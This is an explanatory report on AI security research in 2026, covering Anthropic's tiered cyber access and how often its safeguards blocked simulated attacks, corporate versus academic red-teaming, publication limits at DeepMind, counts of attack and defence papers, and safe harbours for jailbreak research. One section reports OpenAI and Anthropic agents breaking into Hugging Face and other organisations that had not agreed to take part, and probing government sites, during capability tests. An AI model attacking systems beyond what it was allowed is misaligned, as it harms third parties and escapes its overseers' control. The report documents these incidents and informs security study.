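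In August Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5. The customers received the model's findings but couldn't send it instructions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, all of which include its Mythos models:

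| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations whose testers can prove their experience | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

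Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that shut down a service at every tier. Applicants must prove their identity, and Anthropic generally keeps their data to check for misuse. For the two higher tiers, an organisation must also vouch for its security measures, including background checks on staff and control over the devices they use.

Anthropic tested the access tiers on ten simulated multi-stage attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each attack five times per tier, for 50 attempts at each tier. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68 per cent), about the same as the 67.6 per cent it completed with no safeguards.

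The settings separated the first two groups fairly well in the test. Four of 50 attempts still succeeded, though ten scenarios are too few to estimate the rate accurately. At the Red Team level, the filters stopped nothing in this test, so security there depends on choosing the right customers and watching what they do. A test with simulated attacks can't measure whether a criminal could get through the application process or steal an approved user's password.

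Some people in the security industry worry about who makes these choices. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Independent researchers can get Defense Access, but even experienced ones can't apply for the tier that allows authorised break-in tests.

A more basic objection is that this work makes attackers stronger, because a model trained to find flaws for defenders can also find them for criminals, who don't need to wait for a maintainer to approve anything. Anthropic accepts much of this. It wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models, and that the period when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly would be dangerous.

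Anthropic's defence is that other models will soon have the same skill, so the people who look after important software should have a head start. It warned in June that such models could become widely available, including to criminals, within six to 12 months. That warning was reasonable. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has since helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, TechSpot reports. But a head start helps only if people use it to install patches. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

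### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, models under test also attacked organisations that had not agreed to take part. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the attack first, on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, one of the research groups OpenAI asked to examine the episode, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack.

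On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April. Harmful software that Mythos 5 had published also ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. Later that month the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites in several incidents over the summer.

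OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause in training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools until it had additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

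## How in-house research differs from academic research

Anthropic could reassign 150 engineers in August 2026 because it already employed them. A professor who wants to study the same problems has to find money and students first, and usually has only a customer's access to the model. The table compares typical cases, though many researchers have worked in both settings.

| | In a company | At a university |
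|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | Usually the company, according to what it plans to release | The researcher, within limits set by funding and access |
| Access to models and logs | Weights, training data and records of use | The public product, or models with downloadable weights |
| Computing power | Enough to train large models | Usually enough for small models and paid queries |
| What counts as success | A weakness found and repaired | A new result that reviewers accept |
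| How fast results are needed | Days, sometimes hours | Months |
| What may be published | What the company approves | What the authors choose, usually after warning the company |

Microsoft's red team works on the products Microsoft is building. University researchers have more freedom, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that some may choose milder attacks to study because they fear losing their accounts. This observation comes from informal conversations with colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

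Longpre and colleagues also note that outsiders usually can't see the model's raw scores or internal workings, try the version from before safety training, or count on the model staying the same until an experiment ends. When a chatbot refuses a request, outsiders often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter.

Computing power matters most when an experiment involves training. The 2025 study of backdoors planted with 250 documents trained large models from scratch, which few university groups could have paid for.

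A university researcher needs a result that reviewers consider new. According to *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026), one new way to make a system fail is often enough. A company's engineers also have to stop the failure, and at OpenAI a flaw stays open until the corrected software is in use.

In-house teams often have to respond to security flaws quickly. BlackBerry fixed the Cylance bypass within three days, and the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to deal with the Fable 5 jailbreak. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* that journals can take months or years to publish a paper. AI researchers therefore post much of their work online before review.

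### Why Carlini left Google DeepMind

On 5 March 2025 Nicholas Carlini announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to join Anthropic for a year. Google had merged Google Brain, the group he originally joined, into DeepMind. Carlini no longer believed that DeepMind's leaders supported the kind of security and privacy research he wanted to do. He had no complaint about his colleagues or day-to-day managers.

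His disagreement with the leadership was about publication, on which he held two principles:

1. Research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default. The field has a lot to learn in a short time, so researchers need to learn from one another.
2. Scientific papers should be written for scientists. They shouldn't read like press releases or hedge like legal documents, and they should report what is true even when the authors wish it weren't.

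Carlini says that getting a paper approved at Google became considerably harder over several years. Outsiders might not have noticed because he kept publishing, but he says he managed this only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". A less famous researcher might not have succeeded. He kept the details of his complaints inside Google, so readers can't tell which papers the company delayed or why.

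He considered a new security non-profit as an alternative to Anthropic. He had several potential funders for it and had worked out much of the logistics. He also briefly considered a university post.

He chose a company mainly because he could influence the design of leading models before their release. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising others on theirs. Finally, the decision was easy to reverse. He could leave Anthropic after two months without harming anyone else, but would have felt obliged to give a non-profit or a university at least two or three years.

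Anthropic also keeps secrets, and Carlini anticipated the objection that he was repeating his mistake. He replied that Anthropic treats training the best models and designing products as commercial work and doesn't publish it, but does publish what it learns about safety because it thinks companies shouldn't compete on that. Some of its security staff don't publish either, because their job is to build known good practice into the product.

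Anthropic has published at least some work on weaknesses in its own systems, such as a 2026 paper on its jailbreak filters. But it had largely fixed those weaknesses before the paper came out, and a company can approve such a paper more easily than one about an unsolved problem.

Carlini's post is one person's view, written before he had worked at Anthropic. He based his opinion of the company on more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff, from junior researchers to founders. He acknowledged he had received "special treatment" and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. He advised readers never to trust a company completely, and planned to reconsider after a year. In spring 2026, Willison still described him as working at Anthropic.

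### DeepMind's publication rules

About four weeks after Carlini's announcement, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report, in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

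Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share ideas competitors could use and results that made Google's Gemini look worse than other models. DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

Rules like these affect security researchers more than most, because a successful attack on a commercial model makes somebody's product look bad, while a paper on a new training method may reflect well on the company. The newspaper's account supports Carlini's complaint that approval had become harder, but it may not be independent evidence, because these reports don't name the seven scientists and he could have been one of them.

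The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) quotes Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who called the restrictions the end of "an era of openness and collaboration". Her company builds AI for scientific research, so it has an interest in open publication. DeepMind's reasons are easy to understand, since Google's 2017 paper on transformers, the design behind today's language models, also helped Google's competitors.

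In April 2025, Google defended non-compete agreements that kept some departing DeepMind employees out of the industry for up to a year. It called the agreements standard, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025).

The other dispute was over Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the model card was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published it a week later. Fortune noted that OpenAI had also published the safety document for its Deep Research model weeks late.

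The rules did not stop every unfavourable paper. In October 2025 DeepMind researchers helped publish the successful attack on Google's own Model Armor filter. But outsiders can't know how many papers DeepMind never released.

### More attacks than defences

Zhang argues that AI security research rewards attacks more than defences. For the main evidence, Zhang took the papers cited in 16 reviews of research on AI security and privacy and classified them by their main contribution. Attack papers demonstrated, improved or evaluated a way to exploit a weakness. Defence papers prevented, detected or limited such attacks, or proved that a model could withstand them. Zhang usually classified a paper from its title and the review's description, and used the abstract in unclear cases. Zhang left out surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant contribution.

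| Where the papers appeared | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| All, including preprints and others | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

Among the AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI each had more defences than attacks. The computer-vision conference CVPR had more than four times as many attacks as defences.

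Zhang thinks attacks are easier to publish because, as Tramèr and colleagues also noted, an attacker needs only one success while a defence has to withstand every attack. One reply is that researchers have to learn how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang accepts this for new areas, but not for adversarial examples or model extraction, which researchers have studied for years.

The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are included. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers. One review, on black-box attacks, accounts for 172 of the attack papers and 5 of the defence papers. Without it, the totals are nearly even, at 615 and 558. Leaving out a review of provable defences instead gives 768 and 401. Zhang acknowledges that the data cover only papers the reviews cite, not everything the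 field has produced.

Unpublished work could also distort the count. Companies have strong reasons to protect their models but little reason to explain how they do it. One of the 16 reviews, on stealing models from phones and other devices, reports no known industry defences against several kinds of theft. Some products may have such defences that companies keep private, which would partly explain why public research looks short of them.

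Zhang sorted papers by where they appeared, not by who employed the authors, so the figures don't show whether universities or companies produce more attacks. Zhang suggests that academics are better placed to demonstrate weaknesses than to build and maintain protection for a product. That seems right for defences that need new hardware or constant upkeep. However, employees of Google and other companies have also written many of the best-known attack papers.

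### Joint papers

Many of those papers had both company and university authors, as did the 2024 paper on stealing language models' last layers. Such collaboration is less common across AI research as a whole than the famous examples suggest. Maganur and Kejriwal studied about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025, using a language model to label each one as academic, industrial or mixed based on its authors' affiliations.

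Larger teams are more likely to include both kinds of author by chance. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how many mixed papers there would be if authors joined teams at random. If a share p_A of authors are academics and a share p_I work in industry, the chance that a team of k people includes both is

P(k) = 1 − [(1 − p_A)ᵏ + (1 − p_I)ᵏ − (1 − p_A − p_I)ᵏ].

The first two terms in the brackets are the chances that a team has no academics and that it has nobody from industry. The third corrects for double-counting teams with neither. Suppose 80 per cent of authors are academics and the rest work in industry. A team of five drawn at random then has a 67 per cent chance of including both. If 20 per cent of five-person papers were mixed, the ratio of actual to expected mixed papers would be about 0.3.

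The ratio was between about 0.23 and 0.37 in a typical month and didn't rise steadily over the five years. The number of joint papers grew, but mainly because researchers were publishing more papers overall. Maganur and Kejriwal suggest that the cost of computing keeps the two groups apart, though they didn't measure computing power. Human–computer interaction generally needs less computing than training language models, yet it had the lowest typical ratio of the three subfields they compared, which casts some doubt on this explanation.

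Random mixing is also an unrealistic standard. People mostly write papers with colleagues they see every day, so the ratio for two universities might be well below 1 too. The lack of a steady rise is more informative than the low ratio.

The data have other limits. They cover AI in general, not security, and the figures for December 2025 are incomplete. The language model also couldn't classify 37 per cent of the 2025 papers, so the researchers checked 50 unclassified papers from each year by hand and used the results to estimate the rest. This raised the typical ratio to between 0.33 and 0.47.

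*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) found that industry and academic researchers had jointly written 1,919 of 20,549 papers from two major AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. The share of joint papers peaked around 2020 and then fell. In most years, about 80 per cent of the joint papers had an academic as first author, which suggests that universities usually led the writing. A program trained to recognise joint papers from their abstracts did only slightly better than chance, so working with a company may not change the subject of the research much.

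### Testing without an invitation

Researchers outside a company usually have to test its model as customers, and the company's terms of service often forbid the tests they want to run. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others banned jailbreaks and other ways of getting round safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

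Longpre and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The group withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator copied existing pictures. The group also said that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, so the written terms may overstate the risk, though a researcher cannot know in advance whether the rules will be enforced.

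Several companies already had a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. These promises mostly covered conventional flaws, such as those that give access to someone else's account, rather than jailbreaks. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide for themselves who was acting in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two broader promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who follow its rules on coordinated disclosure, and it would not be the sole judge of whether they acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts.

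A criminal can claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could set up a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts, ideally with independent reviewers. Advance approval works poorly if a company accepts only friendly partners. Neither arrangement protects anyone from criminal charges, which a company can't waive.

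US law leaves some uncertainty for AI researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen of the bug-bounty company HackerOne told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). The US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI testing from the law against bypassing technical protections, partly because it thought the law didn't apply to common testing methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that this view may help researchers threatened with legal action, but that other methods could still be risky.

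Companies have adopted parts of the proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft, though Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, by several of the same authors, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, citing their earlier review of seven companies. It also noted that the field still had no settled norms for reporting flaws in generative AI.

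On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched a safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from terms of service that would interfere with it and promises not to take legal action. The research must concern the company's own system, and the researcher must report it to the company. This is close to the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it applies only to companies that choose to take part.

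CyberScoop reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selected members for its network of testers and commissioned their work, and some worked only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy asked researchers to do no more than necessary to prove that a flaw existed. That is reasonable for a faulty login page, but awkward for researchers who need many attempts to measure how often a model fails. Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish and asked to coordinate the timing.

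The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among AI companies for assessing risks, partly because of its varied work with external testers. Invited testers can get better access than ordinary customers, but the company can stop inviting them.

### The case for working inside a company

Employees can change a model before the public uses it. An academic who discovers that a released model leaks its training data has to persuade the company to act while people keep using it. Outsiders would have needed OpenAI's permission to run the early tests that helped slow its work on Astra.

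In-house researchers can learn from real attacks. Academic papers on poisoning often assume more access to training data than companies give outsiders, and staff with the relevant records can check such assumptions. When they find a defence that works, they can put it into a product that millions of people use, while a professor can publish the same idea and hope that a company adopts it.

Companies can afford to try defences at full scale and keep repairing them, work that seldom produces a paper. If a company publishes its safety research, academics and competitors benefit too.

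### The case against

In-house researchers test the products of the company that pays them, and an unwelcome result can delay a release that would earn the company money. The company can also choose its outside testers. Longpre and colleagues quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which objected in 2023 to letting companies "assign and mark their own homework". Whether employees can change a model also depends on their superiors, and even OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only give advice.

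Secrecy makes this conflict of interest harder to detect. Longpre and colleagues found that outsiders often can't reproduce the results companies report from red teaming their own models. When a company withholds a paper about a flaw, other developers may leave the same flaw in their models, and academics may spend months rediscovering it. Employees who object can resign, as Carlini did, but few can count on another company offering them the same freedom.

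Universities may also lose the people who would have trained the next researchers, but the evidence for this is thin. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to start an education company, joined Anthropic in May 2026, but he went to train models rather than work on security. In Maganur and Kejriwal's data, purely academic and purely industrial papers both increased about three and a half times between 2021 and 2025, so universities were not falling behind in output. Those figures cover all of AI, and they don't show how many experienced supervisors left or how many students had nobody to teach them security.
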